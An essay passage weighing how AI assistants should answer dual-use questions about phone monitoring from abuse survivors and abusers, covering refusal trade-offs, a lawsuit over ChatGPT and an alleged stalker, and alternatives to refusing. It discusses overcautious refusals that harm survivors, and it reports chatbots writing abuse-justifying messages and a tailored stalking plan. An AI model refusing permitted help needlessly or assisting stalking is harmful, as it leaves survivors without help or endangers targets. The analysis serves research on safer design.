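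The professionals still generally supported referrals, because they considered a chatbot's reply to someone in crisis too unpredictable. Some users came to agree. One was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help but later decided it was right. He added that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

Survey participants also rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. Their ratings averaged 3.49 for the short-term effect and 4.07 for the long-term one, so on average they thought the refusals were slightly harmful at first and roughly neutral later. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, and Tang and colleagues warn that their results don't show how common harmful refusals are.

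If a refusal harms a survivor by r, beyond the loss of the answer, answering is better when (1 − p)(b + r) > ph. With p at 0.1 and r at a third of b, an assistant should refuse only if h is more than 12b, compared with 9b when r is zero. But r could be close to zero for a woman who asks a brief question about her phone settings, and it could be negative if the refusal leads her to an advocate who helps her more than the answer would have.

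### The person who isn't in the conversation

The strongest argument for refusing is that answering an abuser can endanger the woman he is asking about, who has no say, gets no warning and doesn't benefit from the answer. A survivor who asks about her own phone can decide for herself whether to risk following the advice.

An assistant may also help him more than a web page would. It can ask which phone she has, explain a step he didn't understand and suggest something else when his first attempt fails. In one test that McGlynn and colleagues describe, Grok tailored a stalking plan to a particular student. Estimates of h based on what he could find by searching may therefore be too low.

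If an abuser finds out where a survivor has moved, he may kill her. Many people would say that helping any number of survivors check their phones slightly faster could not make up for her death, just as we wouldn't let one person die to spare a million others a headache.

In the April 2026 complaint *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Edelson PC, 2026), a woman in San Francisco alleges that her former boyfriend's conversations with GPT-4o seriously harmed her, though she took no part in them. She says he used it to write dozens of reports about her in the style of psychological assessments and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. One report gave him an integrity score of 96 per cent and gave her 26 per cent.

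The complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system shut down his account in August 2025 over suspected activity involving mass-casualty weapons, and that the company restored it the next day. The woman reported him in November. She says OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action, and that he later used ChatGPT to encode a threat that he sent to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

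These are one side's allegations. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. A judge ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May but didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

The complaint concerns ChatGPT's support for the man's beliefs, the reports, and OpenAI's response to warnings, rather than instructions for tracking the woman, so we can't learn from it how much an abuser gains from a technical answer. It also describes months of conversations and a report from the alleged victim, far more information than an assistant has when someone asks a single question about a phone.

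But the case shows why a company that listens only to complaints will hear more about its refusals than about its harmful answers. A survivor who is refused an answer can complain. The woman in this case knew about ChatGPT's part mainly because the man had sent her the reports and copied her in on his emails. When she sued, Edelson PC noted that she hadn't seen his chat logs. If he had quietly asked how to find her, she might never have known that a chatbot was involved.

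Some proposed safeguards would also have drawbacks for survivors. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI could have made its model decline to characterise real, named people. Such a rule might have prevented the reports, but it could also stop an assistant from replying to a woman who names her husband, describes how he checks her phone every night and asks whether this is normal.

Warning signs in a conversation can also mislead. The woman's lawyers cite a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent planning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a law professor's blog post, suggests the title more likely referred to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in mothers starves unborn babies of air, though the professor calls this guesswork. A filter that reacts to alarming words could similarly misjudge a survivor who asks how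 to disappear.

Suspending an account can also harm the user if the accusation is false. The Volokh Conspiracy reports OpenAI's argument that cutting someone off from ChatGPT for every purpose may violate his right to free speech, and adds that the man in the case had no chance to speak at the hearing. An abuser could also exploit a system that suspends accounts based on reports alone. Carl might falsely tell a company that Denise was stalking him, and she could lose her account and any notes she kept in it.

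### Did anyone agree to this?

A defender of answering can reply that survivors haven't consented to refusals either. A woman who can't find out how to check her phone is left worse off so that some other woman will be safer. Requiring the consent of everyone who might suffer would also rule out the guides that NNEDV publishes, since abusers can read them.

This is a good reply when the question is general, because an explanation of how stalkerware works puts no particular person at risk and many people may need it. It is much weaker when someone asks an assistant to find a named woman or get into her account, because her agreement matters and the assistant has no grounds for assuming she would give it.

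The point about severity also needs qualifying, because some survivors need an answer to avoid the same severe harm. If Denise hadn't learned how to scan her son's bag, Carl might have found her new address. A woman might die because an assistant answered her husband or because it refused her. Comparing a death with a headache doesn't help in such cases, and it is reasonable to ask which policy would lead to fewer deaths. The comparison is still useful when most askers want only convenience or reassurance.

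Another argument for refusing is that giving someone the means to do harm is worse than failing to help. By that reasoning, a company does worse by answering Carl than by refusing Denise. But the distinction is less clear when the company offers its assistant to the public as a source of advice. If Denise relies on the assistant and it refuses to answer, the company has some responsibility for what follows, though less than if it had given Carl her address.

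### Can a total be fair?

Even a correct total of a policy's benefits and harms may not settle whether it is fair, because the policy can help some people while harming others. Survivors are in both groups, so a company can't choose a policy simply by siding with them.

There is a good argument that the total is fair anyway. Every survivor has an abuser, so each of them could be helped by an answer or harmed by one. Suppose that each survivor has a 45 per cent chance of asking a certain question, and that each abuser has a 5 per cent chance. If the assistant answers, each survivor's expected gain is 0.45b − 0.05h, which is positive as long as h is less than 9b. That is the same threshold as before, since one asker in ten is an abuser. If survivors didn't know which of them would need an answer and which would have an abuser who asked, each would have reason to accept the policy for her own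 sake.

The argument works only if survivors have similar chances of being helped or harmed, and they don't. A woman whose husband keeps her phone, or who can't read well enough to use a chatbot, has almost no chance of asking. She gets no benefit from the assistant's answers but faces the full risk that he will ask, so even a small h makes her worse off. If a woman's abuser works in IT, he may already know everything the assistant could tell him, in which case a refusal denies her an answer without making her any safer.

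The policy of answering only people who say they are victims raises the same problem. It added 9b to the total in the earlier example, but 45 survivors lost their answers because they were unable or unwilling to say they were victims. Someone who cares only about the total should prefer that policy as long as few abusers lie, but someone who thinks an assistant should treat survivors alike can reject it without disputing the numbers.

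A company could try to allow for this by giving extra weight to the worst harms. If it counted h three times, then with p at 0.1 it would refuse once h was more than 3b, instead of 9b. The choice of three would be a moral judgement that no experiment could prove right. The extra weight would also leave many decisions unchanged. Explaining how to see which devices are signed in to one's own account helps an abuser so little that tripling the harm would hardly matter. An assistant that won't look up a private person's home address would keep refusing with any weight above zero, as long as few survivors need it to answer. The weight would matter most for questions such as what a stalkerware scan can miss, where a survivor could be badly misled without the answer and an abuser might learn something from it.

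## What can an assistant do besides answering in full or refusing?

An assistant can explain how to check a phone for stalkerware but leave out how to hide it. It can also ask whose phone it is, limit its advice to protecting the user's own devices, or add a hotline number. Each choice changes what a survivor and an abuser get from the same question. The assistant's choice depends partly on its developer's rules.

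### What OpenAI asks of its models

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to never letting anyone use them for "persecution or mass surveillance". A man who tracks his former wife isn't carrying out mass surveillance, so this commitment doesn't clearly cover him. The Spec's top-level rules, which users and outside developers can't override, are more likely to keep the models from helping him. Most of these rules are prohibitions meant to stop models from causing direct physical harm or breaking the law, and helping him get into her phone could do both.

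OpenAI also promises users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", which ought to include advice on finding a tracker. But it only encourages outside developers to keep this promise, so the promise doesn't bind the makers of Aimee, the survivor chatbot that runs on GPT. OpenAI also wants a model to "default to inaction" when two top-level rules conflict. That makes sense when the model is about to delete someone's files, but when a survivor asks about her phone, inaction means refusing to answer.

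OpenAI treats ambiguity mainly as a risk of misunderstanding. Its example is a user who asks a model to clean up a computer desktop and loses all their files. The company wants models to notice when an action depends on a guess about the user's goals, and to ask questions "as appropriate". This guidance isn't about users with suspicious motives. OpenAI wants models to follow instructions that could cause harm unless they fall into a category that calls for "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion gives as much help as the model safely can. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company adopted this style of refusal in September 2025.

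A later version of the Spec is organised around five values, according to the 29 October 2026 entry in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements. Two of these values, faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, can conflict when a question is dual-use, much as the older principles could.

Published rules are also a poor guide to what a model will do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Less than two months after OpenAI published the October 2025 version, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote 142 of the 1,600 messages justifying abuse that Lyu and colleagues requested. Outsiders can run their own checks. OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it was releasing some of its evaluation prompts, and researchers could add questions about tracking a partner.

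### Deciding by what the answer makes possible

Developers could ignore the asker's stated purpose and base the decision on what the answer would let someone do. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose this for computer security requests in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for exactly the same actions, because the opening words were different. Since anyone can make up a purpose, the researchers had experts disregard stated purposes and rate requests on five dimensions.

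The table applies those dimensions to partner abuse. The ratings in the last two columns are rough illustrations and don't come from the researchers.

| Dimension | What it measures | Finding spyware on one's own phone | Secretly reading a partner's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Very little | Most of it |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm is if the asker means harm | Low | High |
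| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Low | Low |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer improves someone's security | Significant | Negligible |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often people ask for good reasons | Common | Rare |

A company then sets its own thresholds based on how it weighs the benefit to survivors against the harm abusers could do. Linder and colleagues sketch one very strict policy that allows a request only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. Under that policy and the ratings above, an assistant would explain how to find spyware but refuse to help someone read a partner's messages.

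This approach lets a survivor get help without mentioning the abuse. Because an abuser gains nothing by posing as a victim, the approach also avoids the main weakness of answering only people who say they are victims.

An assistant should still consider the stated purpose. People have a reason to lie to make a request look harmless, but almost no reason to lie to make it look harmful. If a man asks how to see which devices are signed in to an account and adds that he wants to keep reading his wife's email, an assistant should believe him and stop helping.

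Advocates would also need to help rework the scales. Linder and colleagues describe their lowest category of risk partly as harm that affects only reputation or private data and doesn't spread beyond the first target. Exposing one woman's messages fits that description, even if her husband learns from them that she is about to leave. An expert could rate the request higher, because the researchers list physical safety among the effects to consider, but most of their examples involve organisations' computer systems.

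Technical complexity could be a particularly misleading guide to how risky an answer is. The researchers reason that a simple answer may add little to what an attacker could find through a search, and that a small number of highly capable attackers pose much of the risk in cybersecurity. But abusive partners mostly use ordinary menus and settings, so a policy that treated simple answers as safe would allow much of the information they need.

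The framework also rates one message at a time, so an abuser could split a request into several questions that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend separate controls that examine several messages together. A model may also misjudge a single message. Prakash and colleagues found that chatbots often recommended parental-control apps and treated them as legitimate because app stores permit them, even though people can use them to monitor adults without consent.

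### Giving the safe part of an answer

An assistant can also vary how much it reveals. Linder and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 work for the idea that a model can give a partial answer that lowers the risk but keeps some of the value. If someone asks whether a stalkerware scan is reliable, an assistant could explain that a clean result doesn't rule out monitoring but leave out which products scanners miss, since an abuser could use that to choose an app. A survivor would still learn how far to trust the scan, and an abuser would learn only that scans are imperfect, which he may have guessed.

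A partial answer can mislead a survivor who thinks it is complete, so the assistant should tell her in general terms what it has left out. In its September 2025 entry, OpenAI predicted that safe completions would make replies "more helpful and transparent" about such limits. Mentioning that the answer omits ways to hide an app gives an abuser very little help.

The assistant may also cut the wrong part. Before a survivor signs the abuser's tablet out, she needs to know that the tablet will get an alert. A model that learns to leave out sensitive material might drop that warning because it looks like information about avoiding detection.

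Some questions are hard to split into a part that is safe to answer and a part that isn't. If a survivor's abuser has changed her email password, she needs to get back into the account, and general advice about strong passwords won't help her. An assistant can safely suggest the email company's recovery process, which at least tries to establish who owns the account.

### Asking a question first

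An assistant can ask a question to decide whether to answer at all, such as "Is this phone yours?", or only to choose which warnings to give, such as "Could anyone else read this conversation?"

If an assistant asks a question to decide whether to help, an abuser can lie. An honest survivor may do worse than the abuser, because the assistant may refuse if she says the device belongs to her husband or daughter.

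Questions about safety work better because an abuser gains nothing by lying in response. If he claims that someone may be reading his messages, he gets advice to use another device. But the question may come too late for a survivor, because she may already have typed her first message on the phone she is worried about. An assistant can at least save her time by giving a short, useful answer first and putting its question at the end, so that she can ignore it if she has to stop.

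Asking users why they want to know is probably the worst choice, because it makes survivors disclose the abuse and abusers can invent a reason.

### Advice that holds whoever asks

An assistant can answer every question about monitoring with advice on protecting one's own phone and accounts. If a man asks whether his girlfriend would notice an app he has put on her phone, the assistant explains how people check their own phones for such apps and remove them. He may learn something about what she could find, but he gets no help installing the app or keeping it there. A survivor who asks the same question in vague terms gets an answer she can use.

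An assistant's advice has to address the actual problem, and a survivor may wrongly assume that her husband is using an app to track her. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could help if models follow it.

Defensive advice fails when a survivor needs something else, such as a copy of a threat that exists only on the abuser's phone. It can also be inaccurate. To improve it, Prakash and colleagues propose having a model search a collection of checked documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They also suggest training models on examples of good and bad advice. Most of the answers they collected contain faults and couldn't be used for this unchanged, but their experts noted what to correct.

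### Giving a hotline number

An assistant can give a hotline number, which is of very little use to an abuser but doesn't tell a survivor whether an old tablet is still signed in to her account. Prakash and colleagues found that chatbots often told people to contact support organisations or seek legal help, but they doubt that this advice helps much with a technical problem. In 19 comments in their survey, survivors also raised concerns about taking legal action or contacting the authorities.

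An assistant may not recognise when a user needs a referral. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained a version of GPT-5 to detect mental and emotional distress and point people to crisis services where appropriate. D'Rosario (2025) argues in *AI's Next Safety Test* that such work neglects people whose danger comes from someone else. A survivor may show no distress when she asks how to move without her husband finding out, yet she may need a referral more than someone who is upset.

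### Four requests compared

The table outlines what each approach would return for four requests if it worked as intended. An assistant could combine several approaches.

| Approach | "How do I find spyware on my phone?" | "How can you tell if someone is monitoring a phone?" | "How can I see where my girlfriend's phone is?" | "How can I read my girlfriend's messages without her knowing?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
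| Decide by content | Full answer | Full answer, because checking mostly protects people | An answer or a refusal, depending on the company's threshold | Refusal |
| Give the safe part | Full answer | Signs, checks and their limits, but no ways to defeat them | How she can share her location or look for the phone herself | No instructions, but help with saving messages the asker has received |
| Ask first | "Could anyone else read this?" | "Is it your phone?" | "Has she agreed to share her location?" | Nothing to ask, because no reply would justify instructions |
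| Defensive advice only | How to check the phone and its accounts | The same | How to see who can follow the asker's own phone | How to keep the asker's own messages private |
| Hotline only | A number | A number | A number | A number |

When a survivor asks about spyware on their own phone, every approach except referring them to the hotline can lead to much the same answer. Whether that answer warns the survivor about escalation then matters more than which of those approaches the company has chosen.

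Someone who asks about monitoring "a phone" hasn't said whose phone it is. Asking would delay a survivor and wouldn't stop an abuser, who could say the phone was his. The partial answer seems better because it immediately gives a survivor nearly everything she needs.

The hardest case is a man asking how to find his girlfriend's location. If she has lost her phone, he can pass on advice about finding it, and she can follow it herself. If the couple want to share locations, she can turn on sharing from her own phone. An honest man therefore loses little when the answer leaves every step to her. But such an answer doesn't protect a woman whose boyfriend forces her to turn on sharing. Asking him whether she has agreed doesn't help either, because he may sincerely believe that she has. The assistant could mention that she should be able to stop sharing whenever she likes, though he may ignore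 this.

None of the approaches provides instructions for secretly reading someone's messages, but they differ in what they offer instead. The asker might be a survivor whose girlfriend sends threats from an account she denies having. That survivor could use help saving the threats and showing them to an advocate or a lawyer. General advice on keeping messages private would not address the threats, and a bare refusal would give no help at all.

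### What researchers have tried with survivors

Of these approaches, only defensive advice has much evidence from survivors of technology-facilitated abuse. Prakash and colleagues asked 114 survivors whether they could act on chatbots' answers to other people's questions. Their comments mention technical difficulties 92 times and money 43 times, so some survivors may be unable to act on even correct advice if it involves a new phone. Sixty-eight participants raised emotional concerns, and survivors preferred encouraging language to a neutral tone. The survey didn't follow anyone who acted on the advice.

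The researchers didn't test whether an assistant should ask questions before answering, because they had Ruth and Aimee skip their opening questions. The researchers suspect that short warnings specific to each question would work better than Ruth's long standard introduction, but they haven't tested this with users.

Linder and colleagues worked with specialists in cybersecurity and AI safety, and their framework hasn't been tested with survivors. The closest evidence on referrals is Tang and colleagues' study of people who used chatbots for mental-health support. Nobody has shown survivors a full answer and a partial answer to the same question and asked which would help them more.

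### Asking for proof of identity

Verified access would let an assistant give different people different answers. Under Wybitul's 2025 proposal, an assistant refuses requests in the grey zone by default, and users can unlock a category of knowledge by proving something about themselves. The system would work in four steps:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and choose what proof each one requires.
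2. While the model writes an answer, a classifier checks whether the content belongs to one of those categories.
3. If it does, the system looks up whether the user has the right credentials.
4. If the user doesn't, the system may refuse and name the missing proof, or it may allow the answer but keep a more detailed record.

For moderate risks, the proof might be an identity check that costs less than $2 per person. For high risks, it might be a professional certificate, such as one in handling dangerous organisms.

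Wybitul makes a good case for using verification only where an assistant would otherwise refuse. People who don't want to verify are refused, as they would have been anyway, and others can get an answer. If developers also put checks on questions that assistants now answer, legitimate users are worse off. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. There is no such estimate for questions about phones and accounts, which ordinary people probably ask far more often.

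The larger problem is that no certificate shows that a man isn't abusing his wife, whereas a biosafety certificate is evidence that its holder can handle a pathogen responsibly. Wybitul expects identity checks mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators, but they may not deter a husband who thinks he has every right to know where his wife is.

### When someone is watching the phone

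An identity check can also put a survivor in danger. Her abuser may keep her passport or read the inbox where the confirmation arrives. If stalkerware is recording her screen, he can see the check and what she wanted to unlock. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends logging systems that protect privacy. Those systems could limit what the company's staff or a hacker can see, but not what someone who picks up her phone can see.

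Saved conversations create the same risk without any check. D'Rosario points out that when a woman asks a chatbot how to leave safely, the exchange may appear in a sidebar that anyone sharing the device can open. His claim that users can't opt out of storage seems too strong, because OpenAI mentioned temporary chats in its notes as early as June 2025. But a survivor has to know about that setting and choose it before she starts typing.

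D'Rosario wants chatbots to have a quick-exit button that opens a neutral page and clears the session, as many domestic violence websites do. He also wants companies to keep sensitive conversations only if the user agrees. Both changes would help a survivor whose husband looks through her phone, but not if he has stalkerware that copies what she types. Clearing a conversation can also delete a safety plan she meant to keep, so she needs to know what the button does before she presses it.

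D'Rosario also suggests training models to detect and hide conversations that could endanger someone. If a button appeared or a conversation was hidden only when a user mentioned abuse, anyone who knew how the feature worked could tell that she had mentioned it. Putting the same button on every page would avoid this.

Prakash and colleagues suggest telling users about the limits of chatbot advice, either in a banner or in the reply itself. A banner that every user sees reveals nothing about a survivor, but it can't address her specific situation, such as being about to sign a tablet out of her account. A warning that her husband may become violent if she removes the tablet is more useful, but if he reads it, he will learn what she fears. The assistant could instead write that other people who use the account may get an alert. She would learn that he might notice the change, and the sentence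 would look ordinary in any answer about account security.

### Giving the tool to advocates

A company could verify the organisation that helps a survivor, so that she doesn't have to prove anything to the company herself. Some of OpenAI's other services already work this way. Entries that Releasebot collected in late 2026 describe a life-sciences model for approved research customers and a tool for finding images of child sexual abuse, available only to organisations that have applied and been verified.

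*Responsibly Assisting Technology-Facilitated Abuse Survivor Support Ecosystem Stakeholders with Generative AI*, by Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, describes Tech-Buddy, an AI assistant they are developing with retrieval-augmented generation. It is for people who help survivors, such as lawyers and tech clinic consultants. Survivors wouldn't use it directly.

All nine potential users the researchers interviewed said they would use AI in some way. Consultants wanted checklists before an appointment, up-to-date instructions for particular devices during it, and a written summary of the checks afterwards. Lawyers and others without technical training wanted help to work out what was happening, confirm it and then deal with it. One person asked for warnings such as "When you make a change here, this might alert the other person."

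A consultant who knows the survivor can notice when a suggestion doesn't fit. One interviewee said of the chatbot's advice, "I would do the same checks as I would with information I found elsewhere." The consultant can also read the advice on a computer the abuser has never touched. The tool could safely give more detail than a public chatbot because an abuser would have to get past the organisation's own checks to use it.

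The interviewees also worried about their organisations' rules, leaks of survivors' data and the risk of retraumatising survivors. A consultant who types a client's story into the tool creates another record of it, and the client may not know who can read that record. One interviewee complained that some recommendations did not mention possible drawbacks, a fault experts had also found in public chatbots.

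Tech-Buddy can't help a woman who has told nobody about the abuse. It might let a clinic see more clients, or let a lawyer answer a question that now has to wait for a specialist. But Prakash and colleagues knew of only three tech clinics in the United States, in New York, Seattle and Madison, so most of the benefit would have to come through shelters, lawyers and other services that survivors already use. The researchers are still testing Tech-Buddy against general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude. They will gather helpers' experiences and preferences, but the test isn't designed to measure whether clients end up safer.
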